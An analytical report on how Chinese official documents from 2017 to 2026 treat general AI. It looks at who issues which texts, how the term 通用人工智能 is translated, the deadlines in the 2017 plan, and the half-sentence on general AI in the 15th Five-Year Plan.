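# Chinese official positions on artificial general intelligence: timelines, state goals and AI policy, 2017 to 2026

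## Who speaks for the Chinese state on AI, and how policy is made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The heads of the leading American laboratories expect it soon. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan that Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. The Chinese leadership uses the term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), or general AI. The Politburo, the roughly two dozen leaders who head the Chinese Communist Party, first promoted it in a published statement in April 2023. In March 2026 it appeared in the Five-Year Plan, the national plan for economic and social policy. The term can mean either AGI or AI that is usable for many purposes, such as an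 ordinary chatbot.

Chinese planners may treat AGI as near, as distant, or mainly as a label for AI projects they would have backed anyway. If they expected it within a few years, their plans would probably include some sign of that, such as a date, a budget or an office responsible for it. If they thought it distant, they might still fund research but set no deadline. If general AI were mostly a label, the term would appear on subsidies for data centres and industrial software. These signs can overlap, since projects that merely use the label can still receive real funding, and a secret programme might show none of them. Judging between these possibilities depends heavily on knowing which official texts carry weight and what they oblige anyone to do.

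Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, a step beyond AGI. A large model, the usual phrase in Chinese policy, is a big neural network, such as a language model, that serves many tasks; it need not be AGI. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to do the calculations that train and run such models. Chinese officials have a separate category, "intelligent compute", which translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) define as computing power designed for training or using AI models. The definition appears in their translation of *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. That document sets out the AI Plus programme to spread AI through the economy, society and government, and is one of the weightier Chinese policy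 texts on AI.

### Who issues what, and whom it binds

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies, and the Party's ranks higher. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, above all Xi Jinping, play the central role in high-level decisions, while central commissions, the Party's Secretariat and the State Council carry them out. Chinese law ranks acts of the National People's Congress (NPC, the legislature) first, then State Council regulations, then ministry rules. But little of the official writing about general AI is law, so a ranking by political weight is more useful. The order below is partly a matter of judgement, and a reader could reasonably put Xi's speeches above Politburo readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings.

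| Text | Who signs or issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports, plenum decisions | The Party congress, every five years; the Central Committee at its full meetings (plenums) | The whole Party, and through it every state body |
| Politburo readouts | The Politburo; the state news agency Xinhua publishes the summary | Party and state officials, as a political signal without legal force |
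| Xi's speeches | Xi, as Party general secretary | The same officials, who quote him as authority |
| Five-Year Plans | The Central Committee recommends, the State Council drafts, the NPC approves | Every ministry and local government; companies get guidance |
| State Council opinions | The State Council | The provinces and ministries on the address line |
| Ministry plans | One or more ministries | The ministry's own branch of government, down to its local counterparts |
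| City measures | The municipal government or its general office | The city's departments and districts |
| Party newspapers and journals | Editors under Party control | Nobody, though officials read them for the current line |
| Delegates' proposals | Individual delegates to the yearly national meetings | Nobody |
| Company statements | The company | Nobody in government |

The *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, in force since July 2012, govern the documents in the middle of this list (the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China hosts the Chinese text). They require the head of the issuing body to sign off each document. The type of document also matters. An "order" brings regulations and ministry rules into effect. A "notice" conveys what lower bodies must carry out or know about, and an "opinion" sets out views on an important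 question and ways to handle it. Opinions can do more than advise, however. The State Council sent its AI Plus opinions, which contain numerical targets, to every provincial government and ministry.

The same rules forbid a ministry to issue orders to a provincial government, though it may write to the matching provincial department on matters within its own remit. Ministries can also make binding "departmental rules" under the Legislation Law, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains, but a ministry's action plan for AI is normally a policy document, not a departmental rule.

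On 12 March 2026, the NPC approved the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 and adopted a National Development Planning Law, which gave the plan a firmer legal basis. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) presents the law as codifying existing practice, which seems right for the drafting procedure. The more interesting provisions place duties on officials. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) prints the adopted text beside its three drafts. Article 24 requires other national plans to follow the Five-Year Plan, and Article 26 requires ministries and localities to make policies that conform to it. Article 27 gives the plan's main tasks and projects priority for central government funds. Article 34 makes progress on the plan an "important reference" in judging whether a locality or ministry has done its duty.

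The law's practical effect is uncertain. *Two Sessions* (2026), by the consultancy China Policy, interprets the law as a transfer of power from local governments to the centre, but finds the link between plans and budgets underdeveloped and the accountability standards vague. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the same DigiChina forum as Costigan, thinks Five-Year Plans became "high-level guidance" long ago.

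A statement from a high-ranking body does not guarantee action either. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision. The following spring, a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that the call had yet to produce anything of substance.

The speakers at the bottom of the table tend to make the most vivid remarks about AI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that at the national meetings of March 2026, the chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, speaking as a delegate to an advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. His warning is evidence that such talk is permissible in an official setting, but of little else. The same goes for the statement by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, that he wants to build AGI.

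### From a phrase to a subsidy

The policy chain for general AI starts with one sentence in the readout of the Politburo's 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the sentence follows a passage on new energy vehicles and charging stations, and is about the need to develop general AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against risks. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, and Jiang and Feng, in the *South China Morning Post*, identified this as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI, though Jiang and Feng translated the term as AGI.

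Beijing's city government responded within weeks with a set of measures and an industry partnership plan, both with general AI in the title, which aimed to pool and subsidise computing power for companies that train large models. Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, then drafted its own plan for 2024 and 2025. The *石景山区促进人工智能大模型产业发展行动计划* (an action plan for the large-model industry) cited central decisions first and the city's AI plan second, then promised a list of tasks with supervision and evaluation. It planned an industrial cluster for large models, whereas the Politburo had spoken of general AI.

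The national government took far longer. The Premier's annual work report mentioned AI Plus briefly in March 2024, a little over ten months after the Politburo meeting. Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the State Council approved its AI Plus opinions on 31 July 2025. The document is dated 21 August and was published on 26 August, almost 28 months after the Politburo meeting. The opinions hardly carry out the April 2023 line, because their headline targets all concern the use of AI. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

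Plans for individual sectors followed the State Council's opinions. The National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) before the end of 2025. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), also translated by CSET, came out in April 2026, more than seven months after the State Council's opinions, and cites them as its basis in its opening sentence.

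Chongqing, a south-western municipality that ranks as a province, shows how a local government carries out national AI policy. Its general office issued the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an AI Plus action plan, on 13 December 2025, under four months after the State Council's document. The plan keeps the national framework but raises the adoption targets to 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. It names the offices responsible for almost every task. The executive vice-mayor convenes the coordinating group, and the city's development and reform commission runs it day to day. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), an AI plan for 2026 to 2030, is dated 31 July, less than five months after the new Five-Year Plan was released in March 2026. It lists indicators with 2025 baselines and 2030 goals, including adoption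 above 90% and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

In 2023 a city acted on a phrase within weeks, without waiting for a national programme. After August 2025 the cabinet issued its documents first, and ministries and provinces followed. Some signals take years to reach even a ministry. The ChinaTalk contributor points to a 2019 Politburo session on blockchain that the industry ministry quoted in a 2021 policy document.

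Local governments also carry out AI policy through financial incentives and the way they assess state-owned firms. Under Chongqing's 2025 plan, when a state-owned firm books AI spending as research, its assessors should count that spending as profit, so managers no longer have reason to put off AI projects to protect the year's results. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes provincial and municipal incentives for domestic hardware added to national ones, so that companies find it cheapest to do what the state wants before anyone requires it. Local governments have also created offices to promote AI. Xinhua (2025) reported that Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, had opened its own AI development bureau on 28 December 2025.

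These incentives can lead to projects that have little to do with anyone's view of AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the same forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to hit regional targets and national performance indicators, often without regard to the power grid or to demand. The central government tries to curb this in the 15th Five-Year Plan. A new data centre in an inland city is poor evidence that its officials expect AGI, since it more likely reflects what they believe will earn them credit.

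### Summaries, verbs and silences

Readouts are short summaries. The Politburo's April 2025 study session is a good example because its preparation is fairly well understood. Such sessions last about two hours, most of which goes to an expert's lecture. Party staff may spend three months on the lecture and hold up to three rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk, and the aim is usually to fix and broadcast the leader's existing view. The public gets neither the lecture nor the discussion, only a news report with a condensed version of Xi's closing remarks. For this session, that report is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

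Specialists writing about the session in DigiChina's *Forum* drew different conclusions from that report. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leadership hoped to compete by adopting AI widely instead of racing to AGI. Costigan thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI so long as it is useful and has basic safeguards. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the most extreme risks had been on the agenda.

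The verbs in policy documents also need careful reading. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues that China's central leaders deliberately mix clear and vague instructions, to grant discretion in some places and enforce discipline in others. Scholars of Chinese bureaucracy used to hold that the leaders simply issued vague slogans. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which Ang co-authored, applies her idea to 337,056 central laws, regulations and ministry rules from 1949 to March 2023. It sorts their paragraphs into five types, according to whether they prohibit, mandate, authorise, urge flexible action, or leave the matter ambiguous. Three trained coders began with an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.86 after months of practice. This supports the claim that the types are real and that experts can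 tell them apart, but it does not prove that the drafters intended each shade of meaning. The early score is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting a single verb.

The wording about general AI is among the least binding on this scale. The April 2023 wording, to "attach importance to" its development, allows a city to act but doesn't require it to do anything in particular. The Five-Year Plan refers to "exploring" pathways to general AI, which AI Safety in China takes to imply neither a near date nor confidence in any one technical route. By contrast, a superior can check whether the target of 70% adoption by 2027 has been met.

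Omissions from official statements are the hardest to interpret. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the April 2025 readout did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, but she cautioned that it was "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking. Four months later the State Council set a national target for the spread of agents, so their omission in April did not mean that officials were uninterested.

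Some documents are never published. The 2012 document rules provide for three grades of secrecy and let the issuing body decide when, how and through which channel to publish. Published documents may also be incomplete. Chongqing's 2025 plan, for example, is marked under the date as abridged.

Readers can still learn something from an omission when they compare similar documents. Costigan observes that general AI appears in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 but not in the government work report of the same month, and infers that officials think it worth pursuing but not urgent. That seems reasonable, although the work report covers all government work for one year and has to leave out most of the plan. A stronger conclusion would require the same omission in many documents of different rank over several years, written by drafters who routinely attach dates and percentages to their other goals.

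## What the Chinese term for general AI means

The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general artificial intelligence". 通用 (tongyong) means "in common use" or "suitable for many purposes", 人工 means "artificial" and 智能 means "intelligence". On its own, 通用 implies nothing about human ability. The State Council (2017), in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, also applied it to high-end chips, to software and to technical standards for military and civilian use.

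The English phrase "artificial general intelligence" puts "general" next to "intelligence", which invites a comparison with human general intelligence. In the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, the adjective comes before the whole of "artificial intelligence", so "general AI" and "general-purpose AI" are both natural readings. The word order doesn't settle the meaning, though, because the term was proposed for the same concept as "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET described its history to Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* in Kuo's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue the acronym "GAI".

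Hannas and Chang conclude from thousands of Chinese documents on AI that writers use the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Technical writing gives this some support. *从基础智能到通用智能* (From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence), by Miao Qinghai and colleagues (2024), uses the same bracketed form and discusses AGI as a future development. A University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, also pairs the two terms, using a variant Chinese word for intelligence.

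Other specialists apply the term to products that already exist. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveys "general artificial intelligence based on ChatGPT" and advises Guangdong province on developing it. Three of the four researchers worked at a provincial institute for scientific information, whose work is closer to policy than to AI research. Yan Hongxiu's *论通用人工智能之"通"* discusses the philosophical version of this split, which concerns what the 通 in the term should mean. The character could mean that the AI is not confined to one field, or that it resembles human intelligence. Most of the disagreement over Chinese policy documents is about which of these meanings the drafters intended.

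### Definitions and neighbouring terms

The closest thing to an official definition of the term appeared in the state-run *Economic Daily* after the Politburo promoted general AI in April 2023. The newspaper quoted the Politburo's statement and explained the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in the translation Heide gives. It communicates the Party's economic policies, so officials were probably content for readers to understand the term this way. The definition sets no threshold, however, and none of the four qualities requires a system to match human abilities. A chatbot that drafts contracts and writes poems has considerable universality and arguably some creativity. Autonomy and learning capability are more demanding, particularly if learning means acquiring new skills after training.

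The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a different explanation the same year, which Chan (2026), *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes at length. It contrasts general AI with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can do only particular tasks with particular algorithms. Kyle Chan, who writes a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, takes this as a sign that officials mean something like "general-purpose AI". But the passage supports him only in part, because it also calls general AI "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能) and says it has a human-like ability to draw inferences. The newspaper's example is a more modest system that takes in text, images and speech together and uses related experience on a new task. By 2023 the best large models could already do some of this.

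Not all Chinese scientists equate general AI with strong AI. Li Deyi of the Academy of Military Sciences, in his ten questions on new-generation AI, describes general AI as able to solve a wide range of intellectual problems in different situations and to improve by continued learning. He adds that it may become strong, with superhuman ability in one or more fields. One of his questions is whether general intelligence has to be strong. On his account, a system could be general and still worse than a person at most tasks it performs.

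Ministries also use 通用 for large models. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate general large models (通用大模型), meaning those not built for a single sector, with models made for particular industries. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) cites the meeting as a signal that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. That inference goes too far, since the quoted phrase would cover an ordinary chatbot. This is the ministry's clearest use of 通用 in these sources, but it distinguishes between products and doesn't define AGI. Neither the 2017 plan nor the English version of Beijing's 2023 measures defines general AI.

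Superintelligence has its own Chinese term, 超级人工智能, literally "super artificial intelligence". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, used it in 2025 for AI that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. He described AGI, the stage before it, as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities". Wu used the Latin letters "AGI" in his Chinese speech, and so did the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu in the interviews that Chan quotes. Three company heads are a small sample, but their usage is a useful clue, because Chinese speakers who mean the American concept can say "AGI" to avoid ambiguity.

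### One title in several translations

The English title of Beijing's 2023 measures, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, depends on how the translator renders the disputed term 通用人工智能. The rest of the title is easy to translate and announces several measures to promote the innovative development of whatever the term refers to. The Beijing Municipal Government has published an English version of the measures, CSET's translators rendered the title in *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), and several Western analysts have also translated it.

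| Translator | English for 通用人工智能 | What the city appears to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Municipal Government | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", in the text of the measures | An industry that makes human-level AI |
| CSET | "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" | AI with many uses, such as large models |
| Chan | "General-Purpose AI" | The same |
| Heide | "General Artificial Intelligence" | Either |
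| Johnson | "General Artificial Intelligence" in the title, "AGI" in his commentary | A policy objective that officials think achievable |

The city's own translation uses the most ambitious English in the table. It keeps "AGI" even in the items on applying the technology, which include answering residents' questions about government services and customer support in finance. In 2023 those could only have been jobs for existing AI, so "AGI" is a mistranslation there and CSET's version fits much better.

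It fits another item less well. Under the heading of new paths, the city promises work on basic theory, general intelligent agents, brain-inspired intelligence and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a robot or other body. This is research on systems that did not yet exist. The city's English version is "pursue new paths to uncover the potential of AGI for further development", as if AGI had already arrived. Johnson's translation, "exploring new paths toward AGI", treats it as a goal. The Chinese he quotes, 探索通用人工智能新路径, has no preposition. Word for word it is "explore general AI new paths", so an English translator has to decide whether the paths belong to general AI or lead to it.

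Chinese state bodies don't share a common English term either. One city government calls the better customer service it wants "AGI", while an article on AI and science by the state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), uses "general AI". The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry back, keeps the Chinese word order in its English name, although its aims are closer to AGI than those of most state bodies. Johnson describes its task as building agents with core human cognitive abilities, and its 2026 brochure carries the slogan 迈向通用人工智能, "towards general AI".

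Disagreement within organisations is just as common. CSET's translators chose "general purpose" in 2024, while Hannas and Chang, also of CSET, treat the Chinese term as equivalent to AGI. ChinaTalk translated the Politburo's phrase as "general artificial intelligence" but called it "AGI" in the next paragraph. Its examples of earlier official use include a 2019 article in the prosecutors' newspaper about criminal responsibility for "AGI robots", and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing began funding in 2021. In the article, the term probably meant something like AGI, since a lawyer would be unlikely to ask whether a customer-service chatbot could commit a crime. The park's name is much weaker evidence that officials meant AGI.

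### The 2017 wording

The longest-running dispute is over a phrase in the State Council's 2017 plan, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Johnson translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and argues that the plan made generalisable intelligence "a core research target and policy horizon". Others deny that the plan had this aim. For example, a commenter on a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* linked an article whose title rejects the idea that the 2017 plan included a goal of building AGI.

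The phrase occurs once in the plan's Chinese text, as the last of five topics under "big data intelligence theory", one of eight headings in a box of basic research subjects. The plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 refer to brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and to the size of the AI industry, but do not include the phrase.

The grammar allows two readings. The phrase could mean mathematical models and theories *of general AI*, or *general* mathematical models and theories for AI of any kind. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which is closer to the second reading and mistranslates 数学 (mathematical) as "data". The first reading seems more likely, because a few lines further down the same box, the drafters wrote of general computing paradigms for swarm intelligence and put 通用 after the name of the field, directly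 before "computing paradigms". They could have used the same order here if they had wanted general mathematical models for AI. This is only modest evidence, since lists like this one often have several authors.

General AI was therefore probably in the 2017 plan, but as a minor research topic. Chan is right that the plan mentions it once in passing, and Heide is right that the plan rarely mentions general systems. It is also correct that the plan had no AGI goal, if "goal" means one of its stated objectives. But the term did appear. Johnson is wrong to write that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name, and he quotes the term himself two pages earlier.

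Johnson's larger claim has two weaknesses. He presents the phrase as part of the plan's definition of new-generation AI, but the plan lists it as a topic to study. He also relies on the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but generalisation in machine learning means performing well on data outside the training set, which a narrow image classifier can do.

The plan's main text has a passage that would support his argument better, though he doesn't quote it. It calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level, an explicit comparison with people that the disputed phrase lacks. But hybrid intelligence in the plan means people and machines working together, with a "human in the loop", so the comparison applies to the combination and not to a machine by itself. The passage shows considerable ambition for AI in 2017,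 though not the ambition to build AGI.

The dispute also affects how to read the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which includes a clause about exploring development paths for general AI. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The claim is wrong as worded, because the 2017 plan, which the State Council sent to every province and ministry, contains the same six characters. Schaefer could argue that the 2017 phrase was not really about AGI, but the 2026 clause also lacks a definition or a comparison with people, so the same argument would cast doubt on her own example.

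Concordia AI has also called the 2026 mention the first at its level. If that means the level of a Five-Year Plan, the 2017 text doesn't contradict the claim, because it was a State Council plan for one technology. The change in wording still matters. Under the 2026 text, officials are clearly meant to explore the development of general AI, so the second reading of the 2017 phrase no longer fits.

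### Reading the term in context

The safest practice is to translate 通用人工智能 as "general AI" every time, and to conclude that a writer means AGI only when the rest of the passage supports it. The best evidence is an explicit comparison with human abilities, as in Wu's speech. The letters "AGI" in a Chinese text are good evidence when the writer is a researcher or company head, but the English version of a city document is a poor guide to what the Chinese term means. A contrast with specialised AI or with models for one industry suggests the writer means general-purpose AI.

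The tasks attached to the term also help show what it means. When officials want departments, banks or hospitals to use general AI now, they mean existing technology. When they want scientists to explore routes to it, alongside brain-inspired computing or new basic theory, they mean something that doesn't exist yet, which may or may not be AGI. By this test, the 2026 clause is a research use.

The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 is harder to interpret because it mentions no tasks, routes or human abilities. The two newspaper explanations do not make its meaning clear. One makes no comparison with people, and the other equates general AI with strong AI, but its example is close to a multimodal chatbot.

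## General AI in the national plans, from 2017 to the 15th Five-Year Plan

General AI has had a small place in China's national plans. It was probably a minor research topic in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and it didn't appear in another plan of comparable rank until March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan included half a sentence about exploring how to develop it. Neither plan gives a date for general AI. The 2017 plan did set three deadlines for other goals, two of which have passed, so its record gives some indication of how reliable the dates in Chinese AI plans are.

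### The 2017 plan and its deadlines

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* has three steps, each with a figure for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for the related industries that AI is supposed to stimulate. The main goals, in DigiChina's translation, are as follows.

| Deadline | Core AI industry | Related industries | Other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Technology in step with advanced world levels; the AI industry an important new growth point |
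| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies leading the world; AI the main driving force of industrial upgrading |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | China the world's primary AI innovation centre |

General AI is not in any of the 2017 plan's three steps. It appears in a box of research subjects, which has no dates. The nearest dated goals are breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that can learn autonomously, and by 2030 in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence (swarm intelligence comes from many people or machines working together). The well-known 2030 goal, to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, is a ranking against other countries, so China could reach it without anyone having built AGI.

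The industry figures also suggest that the planners did not expect AGI before 2030. They imply that the core industry would grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. A planner would expect this fast but steady growth from a successful new industry, and would probably have projected a different pattern if they expected AGI in that period.

Officials acted on the first deadline. By January 2018, about six months after the State Council released its plan, the industry ministry had a three-year action plan to 2020. It included some concrete metrics, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

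The targets for the size of the core industry turned out to be easy. Published estimates for 2020 ranged from about 150 billion to about 300 billion yuan, depending on what they counted, and official estimates for 2024 were already above 700 billion, far past the 2025 goal. The State Council weakened the targets by not specifying a method of counting. Chongqing's own goal for 2030, over 250 billion yuan, is a quarter of the 2017 plan's 2030 target for the whole country. The national target was probably low, and the current definition is probably generous.

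The 2017 plan's figure for related industries, 10 trillion yuan by 2030, has lasted better. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning ministry, cited a projection that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to AI Safety in China. The two figures may not count the same things, but the arrival of large language models does not seem to have led the planners to choose a larger one.

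The goals without numbers are harder to judge, and the results look mixed. In 2017 the State Council wanted some Chinese AI technology to lead the world by 2025, and that goal was arguably met. Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in March 2026 that Chinese large models were leading the global open-source ecosystem. Chinese companies make the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, though these trail the best closed American models by some months. The 2025 goal for an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessment was met in part. Regulators had algorithm registration and security assessments in place, but in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee was still promising only to strengthen its "legislative research" on AI.

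The state's economic goals for AI slipped. The 2017 plan called for the AI industry to become an important new growth point by 2020, and for AI to become the main driving force of industrial upgrading by 2025. In August 2025 the State Council's AI Plus opinions set 2030 as the date for the "intelligent economy" to become an important growth pole. This is close to the 2020 goal with a date ten years later, though the intelligent economy is a wider category than the AI industry. *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), a report on the AI industry by CAICT, the state's main research institute for information technology, described AI worldwide as gradually moving from "capable" to "useful" during 2025. That description is hard to reconcile with AI already being the main force behind China's industrial upgrading.

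Little seems to happen when a Chinese AI goal is late. The 15th Five-Year Plan opens with a review of what China achieved from 2021 to 2025. The review cites the digital economy's share of GDP and research spending but does not mention the 2017 AI goals, although 2025 was one of their deadlines. A date in a Chinese AI plan therefore prompts ministries to write their own plans and helps companies see where support is likely to go, but it is poor evidence that officials have forecast when a technology will arrive. The 2026 plan gives no year for general AI, and any year it gave would have warranted some suspicion.

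### From the 14th Five-Year Plan to October 2025

The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, had no goal for general AI. It listed AI first among frontier research fields and included work on basic theory, specialised chips, open-source platforms, and tasks such as processing images and language. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted six mentions of AI in the plan and called AI's place in it a "sideshow". Triolo points out in the same forum that officials wrote the plan before the American controls on chip exports and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition.

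That plan had an indicator for the wider digital economy but none for AI. The core digital industries were to reach 10% of GDP by 2025. Their share was already 10.5% in 2024, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the new plan by a project on Chinese legal reform.

Ministries issue narrower documents between Five-Year Plans. In January 2024 the industry ministry and six other bodies published an opinion on "future industries", with goals for 2025 and 2027. These dates apply to future industries as a group, which includes humanoid robots and quantum computers, so they are not a timetable for general AI.

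The CCP Central Committee (2025) adopted its recommendations for the new plan at a plenum on 23 October 2025. On AI, it called for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and the full implementation of AI Plus. It did not mention general AI, so the government's drafters must have added that clause during the winter. The recommendations are much shorter than the plan, and such a detail could easily have been left for later. Still, they are the document that carries the Party leadership's authority most directly, and the omission fits better with specialists wanting general AI included than with the leadership insisting on it.

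### The clause of March 2026

The twelve-character clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI") is the second half of a sentence. The first half encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. No ministry, laboratory or company is assigned the exploration, and it has no budget or deadline.

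The clause and the rest of its section are identical in the *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), which NPC Observer hosts, and in the final text from Xinhua. Officials did change other passages between the two versions. For example, they added the low-altitude economy (drones and small aircraft) to a list of fields that need legislation, and geothermal energy to the section on power.

That section is in the plan's part on "Digital China", in a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Its title is about promoting the iterative innovation of models and algorithms. The goals listed before the clause are breakthroughs in AI theory, better model architectures, and more efficient ways to train and run models. The sentence after it sets the goal of developing general large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models together, with valuable uses driving their improvement.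 The section's last goal is a system for evaluating what models can do.

The sentence about large models is further evidence that the clause on general AI is about research rather than existing products. The drafters used 通用 in two consecutive sentences, first for a kind of AI whose development officials should explore, then for a kind of model that companies already sell and officials should promote. If general AI meant only versatile chatbots, it would be odd to call for exploring how to develop it and then, in the next sentence, for promoting its wider use. The section doesn't indicate whether the drafters had human-level ability in mind.

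The verb 探索 (explore) is weak. Elsewhere in the same plan, officials are to explore "sandbox" regulation, offshore computing facilities, a national balance sheet for managing the economy, and spring and autumn breaks for schoolchildren. In each case, the verb allows people to try something without committing anyone to the result. The plan uses stronger forms nearby. In the next chapter, officials are to "actively explore" the use of digital technology in local health care, and in a box on AI Plus they are to "accelerate" the exploration of new ways to do science with AI. For general AI, the plan uses the verb alone. EUCLERA's English translation has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but "actively" has no counterpart in the Chinese.

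The clause on general AI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page plan. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes this as a sign that its drafters did not understand what AGI would mean. The clause's length is weaker evidence than the post suggests, because the plan covers everything from rural toilets to space exploration and gives many subjects that officials care about a single clause. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan and AI Safety in China counts 30, evidently by different methods. On either count, AI as a whole gets far more room than it did in 2021, and general AI accounts for very little of it. AI Safety in China reads the new plan as mainly about putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous one treated it as a research field. On that reading, general AI entered the Five-Year Plans just as their emphasis moved away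 from research.

### Goals with stronger verbs or with numbers

The clause is easier to weigh beside other goals in the same plan.

| Goal | What officials are to do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | Explore development paths | None |
| Ultra-large clusters of intelligent compute | Study whether to build them | None |
| High-performance AI chips | Develop | None |
| Integrated circuits | Achieve "decisive breakthroughs" along the whole production chain | None |
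| Brain-inspired general intelligence system | Build | None |
| 5G-Advanced base stations | Build | 500,000 |
| Coastal nuclear power | Bring into operation | About 110 gigawatts |
| Core digital industries | Raise their share of GDP | 12.5% by 2030 |

The plan's numbers are for things that officials can count and, in most cases, order someone to build. None of its 20 headline indicators is about AI. Eight are binding, but the one closest to AI, the digital industries' share of GDP, is "anticipatory", which means the government expects the result without promising it. Chips, quantum computers and nuclear fusion have no headline indicators either, although the state is plainly committed to all three. The lack of one for general AI is therefore little evidence by itself that it is a low priority.

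The goals differ much more clearly in their verbs. For integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, the document calls for "unconventional measures", a special mechanism for moving skilled people onto major tasks, and contests in which several teams pursue the same problem. A second list names industries that should become new sources of growth, including quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence. General AI is on neither list. If the planners thought that AGI was close and would decide the competition with the United States, one would expect to find it there.

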